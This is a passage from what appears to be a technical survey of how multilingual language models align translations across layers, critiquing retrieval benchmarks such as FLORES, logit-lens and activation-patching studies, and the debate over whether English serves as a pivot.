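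Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, show what happens without that separation. They took 4,397 nouns from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, in English and six other languages. They fitted a rotation on 3,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,397. For comparison, they also fitted one on all 4,397, so that it had already used the test pairs. These are their P@1 results for Llama 2 13B, with last-token vectors and CSLS:

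| Language paired with English | No rotation | Fitted on other nouns | Test nouns included in fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30.8% | 32.0% | 98.5% |
| Japanese | 24.2% | 6.4% | 98.1% |
| Finnish | 9.5% | 3.9% | 93.7% |
| Thai | 0.9% | 0.4% | 90.2% |

The Thai results make it hard to accept Peng and Søgaard's view that the last column, which they call an upper bound, is a sign that the languages have nearly the same structure. The model matched almost no Thai nouns without a rotation or with one fitted on other nouns, but it matched 90% when the fitting data included the correct translations of the tested nouns.

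The flexibility of the rotation is a more likely explanation. Vectors in this model have 5,120 dimensions, so a rotation has about 13 million adjustable values, enough that it could match even 4,397 pairs of random vectors almost perfectly.

The middle column doesn't rule out a useful rotation, either. The rotation was fitted on only 3,000 pairs in 5,120 dimensions, so much of it is arbitrary, which may be why it made the Japanese result worse. That result rose from 1.7% with 1,000 pairs to 4.6% with 2,000 and 6.4% with 3,000, so more pairs might have helped further. When the prompt asked for a one-word summary, however, the rotation fitted on other nouns raised Japanese from 15.6% to 23.5% but lowered French from 59.3% to 53.6%. These results are for single nouns, and sentences may behave differently.

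### Hidden and fitted alignment

A model doesn't compare sentences by cosine when it processes text. Its later layers multiply the hidden state by fixed weights. If $w$ is one set of these weights, the result for a vector $v$ is

$$w \cdot v = w \cdot c + w \cdot o_L + w \cdot m + w \cdot r$$

When $w$ is at right angles to the language offset, the second term is zero, and the offset does not directly affect what this part of the model computes. The model could then treat the museum sentence and its Swahili translation alike, even at a layer where their raw vectors rarely match. Most models rescale the hidden state before using it, so a large offset can still affect the result indirectly. Even so, a low raw score is weak evidence that alignment is absent, especially if centring or deflation raises it a lot.

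A high score after a fitted rotation shows only that a researcher with known translations can map one language onto the other. The model itself may contain nothing that performs this mapping. Rotations even align separate models that learned different languages and share no processing. Testing whether a model uses the structure that a rotation reveals requires activation patching or another method that changes the hidden states.

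Studies should therefore report the raw score alongside each corrected one, and estimate means, directions and rotations on sentences outside the test set. For a rotation, it also helps to repeat the procedure with the training pairs shuffled. If accuracy on the held-out sentences stays the same, the known translations contributed nothing to it.

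## What a high score leaves open: language identity and easy distractors

A model can match every sentence to its translation at a layer where its languages are still completely separate. Suppose a layer gives each sentence two numbers, the first set by its meaning and the second by its language:

| Subject | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Museum hours | (0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| The price of copper | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
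| Rain | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| A vaccine | (3, 0) | (3, 5) |

The English museum sentence is 5.00 from its translation and at least 5.10 from the other Swahili sentences, so retrieval succeeds. The same is true for all eight sentences, so R@1 is 100% in both directions. But the museum sentence is only 1, 2 and 3 away from the other English sentences, and every sentence in the table is closer to all the sentences in its own language than to its translation. These are straight-line distances, but cosine similarity gives the same result if every point has the same large third coordinate, such as 100.

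### Language clusters in Llama 3.2

Martins and Dunn looked for language clusters in Llama 3.2 1B. They used 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings (Europarl), each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. At every layer, they averaged each sentence's hidden states into one vector, then averaged the vectors for each language to get its centroid. If a layer held no information about language, about a third of sentences would be nearest to their own language's centroid. The actual share was about 99% at layers 1, 8 and 16. On transcripts of TED talks, the lowest share for any language at any layer was 92%, for French at layer 3.

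They also trained a classifier to recognise 200 languages from sentence vectors, with 5,000 sentences per language. Its average F1 score was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. The classifier did best when the script identified the language. It recognised Thai almost perfectly, but scored only about 0.75 for Hindi, which it confused with other languages written in the same script.

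These results rule out the strictest meaning of "language-agnostic" for this model, because a classifier can identify a sentence's language at every layer. They don't contradict weak alignment, since retrieval in the table above is perfect even though every sentence is nearest to its own language's centroid.

Vectors can pass the centroid test even when translations are strongly aligned. Averaging many sentences cancels out their individual meanings and leaves what they share, so a small but consistent difference between languages is enough to pass. If the first numbers in the table were 0, 10, 20 and 30, the centroids would be (15, 0) and (15, 5). Each sentence would be nearest to its own language's centroid, but its translation would be 5 away and the closest other sentence in its own language would be 10 away. Martins and Dunn conclude that language remains the main factor organising the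 vectors at every layer. To show that, they would have to compare each translation with individual sentences in the query's language.

Another of their experiments suggests that the trace of language comes from more than spelling. They collected 70 sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each one, then averaged only the hidden states of the ambiguous sentence. At layer 8, nearly all the ambiguous sentences were closest to the centroid of the preceding sentence's language, even when that language was French and the words could not be French.

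At layer 15, however, all the ambiguous sentences were nearest to the French centroid, whatever came before them. The centroids came from Europarl and the ambiguous sentences from news sites, so the centroids probably reflect parliamentary style or sentence length as well as language.

All this evidence comes from one small model, a limitation Martins and Dunn acknowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, most languages mixed in the two-dimensional projection at layer 13, but a projection can hide a difference that a classifier would find.

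### Pools that mix languages

A direct test of strong alignment adds sentences in the query's own language to the candidate pool. With $n$ sentence pairs, an English query has $2n - 1$ candidates: all $n$ Swahili sentences and the $n - 1$ other English ones. In the first example, R@1 falls from 100% to zero because three English sentences rank ahead of each translation. Subtracting each language's average vector restores it to 100%. A language offset can therefore reduce R@1 to zero in a mixed pool without affecting it in a one-language pool.

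Roy and colleagues introduced the mixed pool with LAReQA, a task that involves matching questions with answers. They noted that researchers could change BUCC and Tatoeba in the same way, but thought this would be somewhat unnatural, since someone collecting translations doesn't need candidates in the query's language. This objection matters for a practical search tool but not for a test of how a model represents sentences.

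With three or more languages, a query has several correct translations, and the score has to count them all. LAReQA uses mean average precision. For each correct answer, this metric takes the fraction of candidates ranked at or above it that are correct, then averages these fractions. A query whose two correct answers rank first and fourth scores (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

*Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024) reports that centring worked well on this test for two weakly aligned versions of mBERT that strongly favoured the question's language. This suggests that language offsets caused much of this preference.

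*MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 retrievers, systems that search for passages relevant to a query. One of its pools contains 240 paragraphs, each in 12 languages. It measured how well each retriever ranked the relevant paragraph in all its languages, using nDCG, a score that gives more credit to higher places. It also measured how often the version in the query's language scored higher than its translations.

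| Retriever | nDCG, out of 100 | Query's language preferred |
|---|---|---|
| pplx-embed-v1-4b | 94.9 | 51.5% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 69.9 | 99.9% |
| LaBSE | 64.7 | 24.0% |
| BM25, which counts shared tokens | 23.3 | 98.8% |

A retriever with no language preference would rank the query's language first one time in twelve (about 8%). Even LaBSE, an encoder trained to match translations, did so three times as often. Across the 33 retrievers, those with higher nDCG tended to have a weaker preference (correlation −0.40).

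Such a preference is compatible with strong alignment, because the preferred paragraph is still a correct answer. Strong alignment fails only when an irrelevant paragraph in the query's language outranks a relevant one in another language. Jang and colleagues therefore record separately whether the first result has the right content and whether it is in the query's language. They also consider some preference for the query's language desirable, since people want results they can read.

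These retrievers were built for search, so their results are weak evidence about the hidden states of an ordinary decoder. For decoders, the closest published equivalent is the stricter score from Ravisankar and colleagues, which adds wrong candidates in the same language.

### How FLORES was assembled

Even when all the candidates are in one language, a translation can be the nearest candidate when the model represents only part of its meaning. The more the other candidates differ from the translation, the less of its meaning the model has to represent. Many studies of decoders take their candidates from FLORES.

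Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, describe how they built the 101-language version that later grew into FLORES-200. They chose random English articles from a news site, a collection of children's books and a travel guide. From each article they took consecutive sentences, typically three to five, from a single paragraph. Professional translators then translated the resulting 3,001 sentences, which came from 842 articles. One of the two public sets has 1,012 sentences from 281 articles, or about 3.6 per article.

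Kargaran and colleagues use the first 100 sentences of this set. If the file keeps each article's sentences together, those 100 come from about 28 articles. A typical query then has two or three distractors from its own article and about 97 from other articles. A model that could tell only which article a sentence came from would get an R@1 of about 0.28 and a mutual match score of about 0.16. A language could therefore get a mutual match score of 0.15 even if the model can't reliably match its individual sentences.

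Choosing 100 sentences at random from the set would make the test easier, because on average there would be only about one distractor from the same article for every four queries.

To score close to 100% on the first 100 sentences, a model also has to distinguish sentences within a paragraph. It may not need their full meaning to do this, since neighbouring sentences usually mention different events, people or figures. Chen, Heffernan and colleagues (2023) observed in *xSIM++* that FLORES candidates overlap little in meaning, and that existing methods often make no errors on them.

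### Names, numbers and faulty translations

Matching names is an obvious shortcut. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which worked with the 997-sentence FLORES set, counted about 640 sentences with named entities, such as people and places. If each had a name that appeared in no other candidate, a model that matched only names would get an R@1 of about 64%. The real figure would be lower, because sentences from one article often share names and many languages spell them differently. But numbers, quotation marks and sentence length could also help the model find the right sentence.

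In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested how much names contribute to translation scores on FLORES. Each of their mock translations contained only the names from the English sentence, followed by the word "dummy" fifty times. In languages with the Latin alphabet, the mock translations averaged 0.29 on BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference. Taguchi and colleagues consider this a warning sign, but the score is tiny if it is on the same 0–100 scale as their other BLEU results.

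It is also weak evidence about retrieval. BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words, and the dummy words lower the score. But in a retrieval test, a single rare name can be enough to identify the right candidate.

Their check of the translations themselves is more relevant. For each of four languages, a native speaker assessed the first 50 sentences of the 997-sentence set. They judged 34 correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar. There was only one assessor per language. Many of the errors were small, especially the spelling errors in South Azerbaijani, but 13 of the Jinghpaw translations had critical errors.

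In one of these, the English sentence says that at 11:20 the police asked protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic was building up. The Jinghpaw version says that at 11:20 people were told to move sideways and organise the houses that blocked the way. A model could match the two by the time alone, and the test would count it as a success. But a model that represented both sentences accurately might fail to match them, so a low score in a language like Jinghpaw may partly reflect poor translations.

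### Near-miss distractors

A harder test adds candidates that keep the translation's topic and most of its words but change its meaning. For the museum sentence, one such candidate would be "The museum closes late on Sundays".

Chen and colleagues automatically generated near misses for FLORES sentences by replacing names and numbers, swapping adjectives for their opposites, and adding or removing words such as "not". For example, "in good shape" became "in bad shape". This expanded the pool from 997 English sentences to 44,086, of which 86% had replaced names. A query in another language must retrieve the unaltered sentence.

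The near misses reveal errors that ordinary FLORES candidates do not. *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content* (2024) reports error rates for LASER, a multilingual encoder, on 199 languages paired with English. LASER made no errors in about a fifth of the languages with the original candidates, but its error rate was at least 7.2% in every language when the near misses were added.

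Chen and colleagues also checked which test better predicts how useful an encoder is in practice. For ten low-resource languages, they used different encoders to find translated sentences on the web, then trained a translation system on what each encoder found. The encoder that scored higher on the original test led to better translations in 35% of 550 pairwise comparisons, compared with 72% for the test with near misses. The 35% is below chance, probably because the original test often produced ties, which their formula counts as wrong.

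Near misses can make even a tiny pool difficult. In *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*, Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025) had GPT-4 write four near misses for each sentence in a set of German and French news. Five embedding models picked the translation from the five candidates between 82% and 95% of the time. If each distractor has the same, independent chance of outscoring the translation, an R@1 of 90% implies a chance of 2.6% per distractor with four near misses, but only 0.1% in an ordinary pool of 100.

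They also examined near misses that differed from the original by a single word. Replacing a proper noun lowered the similarity to the source sentence more than replacing any other kind of word, in both languages and all five models. This is fairly direct evidence that names strongly influence sentence vectors, at least in models trained to compare texts.

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to more than 275 languages. A program converts an English sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one element of the graph, and writes a new sentence from the result. The change may negate the sentence, swap who did what to whom, or replace a word with its opposite or a more general word, such as "penguin" with "bird". The model passes if its embedding of the original sentence's translation is closer to the original than to the altered version, so chance is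 50%. None of the 14 embedding models passed every time, and negation was the easiest change to detect.

These results may overstate how well the models detect changes in meaning, because writing a sentence from a graph can also change its wording and length. On FLORES, the median length fell from 24 to 20 tokens, and some altered sentences read very strangely. The original could score higher for these reasons alone. Comparing the original with a sentence written from the unchanged graph would show how much these differences matter.

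Raw decoder hidden states have had fewer tests of this kind, though the scores that Ravisankar and colleagues designed do use near misses.

### Text the model has already seen

A model may also have been trained on the test sentences, because FLORES-101 has been public since 2021. Bloomz, a multilingual chat model, is known to have been trained on FLORES. Tan and colleagues compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reported training on FLORES. Bloomz had BLEU scores between 40 and 90 when translating FLORES into several languages, including Tamil, Odia and Malayalam. On other collections, its scores from English into those three languages were close to zero, so it had memorised the FLORES translations. It often produced them even when the source sentence was reworded, while Llama showed little sign of memorisation.

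Tan and colleagues suggest detecting memorisation by replacing the names in a sentence and checking whether BLEU falls. Replacing all the names lowered Bloomz's scores by 10 to 20 points, but it also lowered Llama's by about 10. The reference translations still contained the old names, so even a correct translation would lose points, and only the difference between the two models' drops is evidence of memorisation.

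Tan and colleagues did not test retrieval. Training on pairs of translations might bring those particular pairs closer together, and memorisation could affect last-token vectors, as it may with Bible verses. No one has measured either effect for FLORES.

It is hard to establish how often FLORES appears in other training data. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes a search of one collection of training text, in 208 languages, for the first ten tokens of each FLORES sentence. There were no matches in 72% of the languages, but 7,155 in Samoan. The collection's creators had tried to exclude FLORES, so other collections may contain more of it.

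A leak could also make alignment scores look like better predictors than they are. Researchers often compare these scores with results on Belebele, a reading test that takes its passages from FLORES. If a model had been trained on more FLORES text in some languages than in others, both its alignment scores and its reading scores could be higher in those languages.

### Controls for a careful study

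Scoring the input-embedding layer shows how well translations match before the model processes them. These matches can come from shared tokens, but also from information about individual words learned in training, so the score doesn't measure surface clues alone.

An untrained model with random weights does isolate them. Random vectors with 2,048 numbers are nearly at right angles to one another. At the input layer of such a model, the cosine between two averaged sentences is therefore approximately

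$$\frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}}$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the numbers of times token $t$ appears in each sentence. This is simply a measure of how many tokens the sentences share. Suppose an English query has 20 different tokens and each Swahili candidate has 25. If the translation shares a name, a year and a full stop with the query, their cosine is about 0.13. A distractor that shares only the full stop has a cosine of about 0.04. The untrained model finds the translation without any knowledge of either language.

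A character-overlap baseline compares short sequences of letters, so it can detect related words and names even when their spellings differ slightly. Search researchers often use BM25 for a similar purpose. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025), for example, uses it as a control.

In tests by Jang and colleagues, BM25 had an nDCG of 23.3. A system that ranked the relevant paragraph in the query's language first and found none of its translations would score 19.6, so shared tokens seem to help little across languages. But those tests matched questions with paragraphs, and a sentence probably shares more tokens with its own translation than a question does with a translated paragraph.

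The remaining controls are near misses, a mixed pool and fresh text that the model can't have seen. One candidate for fresh text is BOUQuET, published in 2025, for which linguists wrote new sentences in eight languages. It is fresh only for models whose training data predates it. Few studies of decoders include any of these controls:

| Control | Use in studies of decoders |
|---|---|
| Input-embedding layer | Von Rad and colleagues include it in their curves; Kargaran and colleagues plot its vectors |
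| Untrained model | Not in the main experiments of Kargaran and colleagues, Ravisankar and colleagues or Al Ali and colleagues |
| Character overlap | Not in those experiments either; the closest is a tokenizer-based score in Al Ali and colleagues |
| Near misses | Ravisankar and colleagues; Al Ali and colleagues use one of their scores |
| Mixed pool | Ravisankar and colleagues, with a few same-language distractors per query |
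| Fresh text | Al Ali and colleagues use BOUQuET, but only to check translation quality |

Plotting these controls alongside the ordinary layer curve would make the curve much easier to interpret. If the ordinary score rose well above the untrained model's but the near-miss score stayed close to chance, the layer would probably represent topics and names better than complete meanings. If the ordinary and near-miss scores were both high but the mixed-pool score was low, the layer would represent meaning in detail while still separating the languages.

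Results are harder to interpret when a mixed pool also contains near misses. "The museum closes early on Sundays" and "The museum closes late on Sundays" differ in one important detail but share a language and most of their meaning. A model could represent both sentences and the Swahili translation of the first accurately, yet still place the two English sentences closer together than the first sentence and its translation.

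## Whether the shared layers are English or neutral

High retrieval scores against English in the middle layers fit two accounts. In one, the model turns every language into something like English, so the Swahili museum sentence moves to where the English one already was. In the other, the model maps all languages, including English, into a neutral space. That space could still be biased towards English, because English text did most to shape it.

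Retrieval against English can't distinguish these accounts, because the cosine between two vectors is the same whichever of them moved towards the other. The cosine also stays the same if we rotate all the vectors in a layer together, so a retrieval score depends only on how the sentence vectors lie relative to one another. It doesn't show whether they lie near the vectors the model uses for English words, near those for Chinese words, or far from both.

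### What all-pairs retrieval adds

Matching every pair of languages gives more information. Suppose English is at the centre, and the vectors of other languages differ from the English ones by independent errors. If the typical error is 3 for German and 4 for Hindi, German and Hindi translations are about 5 apart, because the squares of independent errors add (9 + 16 = 25). Every language would then match English better than it matches any other language.

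A neutral space would produce almost the same distances as an English-centred one if the model represents English most accurately. If the errors from a neutral centre are orthogonal, with sizes of 3 for German, 4 for Hindi and 0.5 for English, then German is 3.04 from English, Hindi is 4.03 from English, and German and Hindi are 5 apart. All-pairs retrieval can therefore provide evidence against an English centre, but it can't confirm one.

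If two other languages match each other better than they match English, that would be a sign against an English centre. *From Neurons to Semantics* reports a possible case in Llama 3.1 8B. Its neuron-based mutual match score is 0.76 for German and French but 0.73 for English and German. With only 100 sentences, a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance. Italian and French scored 0.84, but the published comparison doesn't pair either with English.

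Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, compared all pairs of 31 languages in four models using average neuron-wise correlation (ANC). To compute ANC, they correlated each hidden-state dimension's values for a set of sentences with its values for their translations, then averaged the correlations over all dimensions. A constant offset between languages doesn't lower ANC, because correlation subtracts out averages. But ANC doesn't measure whether a translation is the nearest candidate.

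ANC was higher between two high-resource languages than between pairs that included a low-resource one, and higher within language families and regions than across them. If the model converted each language to English separately, with unrelated errors, related languages should not be especially similar. However, related languages share many words, which could give them similar errors.

In a two-dimensional projection of the middle layer of Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, Chinese overlapped with French, and English and Russian overlapped with Indonesian. Some languages were separate from the rest. Wilie and colleagues therefore describe a shared core with separate fragments around it. Perhaps neither the English nor the neutral account holds for every language.

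### Decoding the middle layers into words

The logit lens is a method that does depend on where the vectors lie. It takes the step that normally turns the final hidden state into a prediction and applies it to the hidden state $h$ at an earlier layer:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Uh)$$

The matrix $U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so $Uh$ gives each token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

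In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave a fifth French word, "fleur". The final layer predicted the correct translation, 花, but some middle layers gave the English word "flower", even though the prompt contained no English.

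When the 80-layer version of Llama 2 translated into Chinese, no language stood out in layers 1 to 40, the English word was more probable than the Chinese word in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word was more probable in the last ten.

Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers as working with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, rather than as first translating into English. They measured how closely the hidden states point towards the output vectors of the whole vocabulary. Up to layer 70, this was about 20% of the value for a typical token, and it then rose to 30%. Most of the hidden state therefore has little effect on the decoded word and could hold other information.

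The logit lens can also make a slight preference for English look like a complete one, because softmax is exponential. If the logit for "flower" is 5 higher than the logit for 花, "flower" is about 148 times as probable, even if the hidden state points only slightly more towards it. The logit lens also decodes the word the model is about to produce, while retrieval compares sentences it has just read. English words decoded from intermediate layers during a translation task therefore don't prove that the vector of a Swahili sentence has become English.

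Tokenization may explain part of the English phase. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese word became probable at about the same time as its English equivalent. With French, German and Russian words, the English equivalent became probable first. All the chosen Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is shorter when a language has its own tokens.

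*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) extended the method to freely written sentences. For each word a model wrote, Schut and colleagues checked whether the English equivalent had appeared at an earlier layer. When the models wrote in Mandarin, it had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Aya was trained on 23 languages, the most of the four. The English equivalent appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words. Schut and colleagues conclude that these models make their main choices of meaning in a space centred on English.

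But searching only for English words can't show how often other languages appear. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the intermediate layers of smaller models for correct answers in 36 languages as the models translated single words. English made up 48.5% of the correct intermediate answers in Llama 3.1 8B and 30.7% in Aya 23 8B, and most of the rest were in other high-resource languages. The task instructions were in English, which may have raised its share. These results fit a shared space that lies near the words of several high-resource languages, especially English.

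If the shared space leans towards the main training language, changing that language should change the lean. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared models with different training mixtures:

| Model | Main training language | Language decoded from the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | English | English, even for Chinese text |
| Baichuan 2 | Chinese | Chinese, even for English text |
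| BLOOM | None | No clear language |

They also compared last-token vectors for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. In all these models, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. BLOOM's translations were aligned even though its middle layers didn't decode into English, so a model can have shared representations without an English-like space. But they compared only average cosines, which don't show how often BLOOM would have retrieved the right translation.

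The "semantic hub" of the title is this shared space and is unrelated to the hubs that distort retrieval. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that the shared space extends beyond language. When Llama 3 completed a sum with a numeral, its middle hidden states were close to the English word for that number. English words may simply be the nearest labels for many of the model's concepts.

### Moving concepts between prompts

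Decoding shows what a hidden state resembles, but not how the model uses it. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether Llama 2 7B keeps concepts separate from languages. They copied the last hidden state of a prompt for translating "book" from German into Italian into a prompt for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. The result depended on the layer:

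| Layers patched | Output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied state changed the output language but not the concept. The model therefore seems to determine the output language before the concept. Two explanations remained. The model might represent "book" in the same way for every input language, or it might have a separate representation of "book" for each input language, such as German or Dutch, and a separate route for translating each one.

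To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the same word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each state is a shared concept $z_C$ plus a language part $z_\ell$, the average over $k$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell}(z_C + z_\ell) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell} z_\ell$$

Averaging the states across languages preserves the concept. When Dumas and colleagues patched the average into the French–Chinese prompt, the model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than when they patched in a state from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain. If the concept and the language were entangled, the average across languages would be a mixture that the model should translate poorly. The improvement also appeared in several other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B.

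This is good evidence that languages share concepts, at least for simple words, and that the model can use them, which retrieval alone can't show. But it doesn't show that the concepts are neutral, because the average would work just as well if the model turned all five words into something like English "book".

Schut and colleagues tested this with steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states as the model writes to push the output towards a topic. For example, the vector could be the hidden state for "love" minus that for "hate". Vectors made from English text steered output in other languages better than vectors made from text in the output language itself. Schut and colleagues argue that in a universal space, vectors from all languages should work about equally well.

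That holds only if the model represents all languages equally well. Even in a neutral space, English sentences could give the most accurate estimate of the direction for "love" because the model has read more English, and English vectors would then work best. The steering result is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a pattern of distances with English at the centre.

### Measuring overlap between neurons

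Another approach compares which neurons respond to a sentence and its translation. A neuron here is one unit of the small network that processes the result of attention in each layer. *From Neurons to Semantics* records each neuron as on or off for every token, takes the position-weighted mean, and searches for translations as usual. The table compares this with ordinary hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, for the better-supported languages in Tatoeba:

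| Direction | Hidden states | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| From English | 23.9% | 67.8% |
| Into English | 54.7% | 65.1% |
| Both at once | 16.9% | 57.8% |

The paper attributes the gap between the first two hidden-state results to richer representations of English. But the gap nearly disappears when neurons from the same model are compared instead, so it probably comes more from how cosine similarity compares hidden states. Recording each neuron only as on or off gives every neuron the same weight, so a few very large values can't dominate the comparison. Comparing neurons can therefore reveal matches that ordinary retrieval misses, but it can't show whether the shared space is English, because the score still depends only on which sentences resemble each other.

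In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) listed, for each language, the 1,000 neurons in the first 20 layers of Llama 3 8B that did most to move that language's hidden states towards the shared space. Each list contains about 0.2% of the model's neurons. Of the neurons on either the Dutch or the Italian list, 75% were on both. For Japanese and Dutch, the figure was 39%.

They then switched these neurons off. Translations had been more similar than unrelated sentences, and this difference shrank sharply. Switching off 1,000 random neurons had almost no effect. They also measured answers to factual questions that the model had originally answered fairly well, using F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer:

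| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original F1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without the selected neurons | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The selected neurons clearly matter for answering questions, but perhaps not only because they align languages. Dutch and Italian kept more of their alignment with English than Japanese and Korean did, yet answers in Dutch and Italian got much worse. The random neurons are a fairly weak control, since neurons chosen because they move hidden states a long way may have larger effects on everything the model does.

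The study can't settle whether the shared space is English, because Tezuka and Inoue assume it is centred on English. They define its centre as the average of the English vectors and those of the other language, so any neuron that moves Japanese towards English counts as moving it towards the shared space. They also found that Japanese and Korean didn't fully merge with the other languages, even in the middle layers.

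### Predicting translation quality from alignment with English

Al Ali and colleagues used translation to test whether the shared layers are English or neutral. If a model translates Hindi into Italian by way of English, the quality should depend more on how well each language aligns with English than on how well the two align with each other. The researchers tested all pairs of 44 languages in both directions, using five example translations in each prompt and no English instructions.

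Their first measure of quality was chrF, which counts the short character sequences that a translation shares with a reference. chrF scores aren't comparable between target languages, because a Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter. They therefore correlated alignment with quality across source languages for one target at a time, and averaged the results. The table gives the highest correlation among their alignment scores, and the best weighted mix of the two kinds of alignment.

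| Model | Source with English | Source with target | Best mix | Weight of source with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B base | 0.818 | 0.594 | 0.820 | 20% |
| Qwen3 14B instruct | 0.817 | 0.634 | 0.817 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B base | 0.667 | 0.701 | 0.758 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B instruct | 0.778 | 0.757 | 0.829 | 64% |
| Ministral 3 14B base | 0.876 | 0.811 | 0.876 | 0% |
| Ministral 3 14B instruct | 0.634 | 0.425 | 0.634 | 0% |

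Alignment with English was a better predictor than direct alignment between source and target in five of the six models. Adding direct alignment barely helped in Qwen and Ministral, but in both versions of Gemma, the best mix of the two gave direct alignment most of the weight.

To compare all targets at once, they used a second measure of quality. It is the logarithm of how much more probable the source sentence $x$ makes the translation $y$, averaged over the translation's tokens:

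$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

This let them include the target's alignment with English. The best mix of all three alignments correlated with quality at 0.68 to 0.91 and gave little or no weight to the direct one. For Gemma's base version, the weight of the direct alignment fell from 72% in the first analysis to zero in this one, so the conclusion for that model depends on the method.

Al Ali and colleagues take these results as new evidence that models use English as a pivot. But a language's alignment with English is strongly correlated with its alignment with other languages. Across languages in Qwen3, this correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.996 depending on the method, and was 0.95 for ordinary retrieval with position-weighted vectors. Alignment with English may therefore mainly measure how well the model handles a language in general.

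Al Ali and colleagues recognise this problem, so they looked at weighted mixes as well as separate correlations. But a mix can also favour English even when the model doesn't pivot through it. Suppose translation quality for a given target depends only on how well the model understands the source, and that this understanding has a variance of 1 across languages. Both alignment scores measure this understanding, with independent errors. The error variance is 0.2 for alignment with English and 1 for alignment with the target, because the target's own vectors are less accurate. The correlations with quality are then 0.91 and 0.71. The best mix reaches 0.93 and gives alignment with the target a weight of 17%, which is close to the pattern in Qwen3's base version.

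A useful control would replace English with another well-represented language, such as French. If alignment with French predicted translation from Hindi into Italian as well as alignment with English did, the results would not be evidence for an English pivot. Al Ali and colleagues' main experiments don't include this control. Repeating the experiments on a model trained mainly on Chinese would be another good test.

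They repeated the analysis on seven pairs of closely related languages, and the direct alignment received 84% to 88% of the weight in the three base models. They suggest that models may not go through English when direct translation is easy. This is tentative because it rests on 14 translation directions and related languages share many tokens. For Gemma, the best predictor was the tokenizer-based score, which contains no information about hidden states.

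### The objection from token length

Mitra and Kumar argue that English appears to be a pivot only because English text takes fewer tokens. They list Wendler et al. and Schut et al. among the studies that rely on the cosine similarity between averaged hidden states.

This objection misdescribes the main evidence from Wendler and colleagues and from Schut and colleagues, which does not depend on averaging two sentences of different lengths. Wendler and colleagues decoded the hidden state of a single token, the last in the prompt, and compared it with the vocabulary vectors. Schut and colleagues relied on decoding and steering, and used cosines to compare steering vectors. The objection applies more directly to Al Ali and colleagues' second translation analysis, where the average cosine of position-weighted vectors was the best predictor in three of the six models.

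Mitra and Kumar's formula also predicts the opposite bias. It gives longer texts higher cosines, so a language with short texts should look less central. For example, if the noise ratio $r$ is 10, a Swahili sentence of 40 tokens has an expected cosine of 0.73 with an unrelated English sentence of 20 tokens, but 0.80 with an unrelated Hindi sentence of 40. When the English texts are shorter, as in this example, token length would hide a special role for English.

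Their experiments with natural languages can't show whether English is special, because they tested only English–French and English–German, with no pair that excluded English, such as French–German. Their broader claim rests partly on programming languages, but Python's place among those is weak evidence about English. They also found that token length explained 52% to 75% of the variation in how close Python was to the other programming languages.

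They recommend CKA instead. It starts with two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, whose matching rows are the hidden states of matching tokens in the two languages:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

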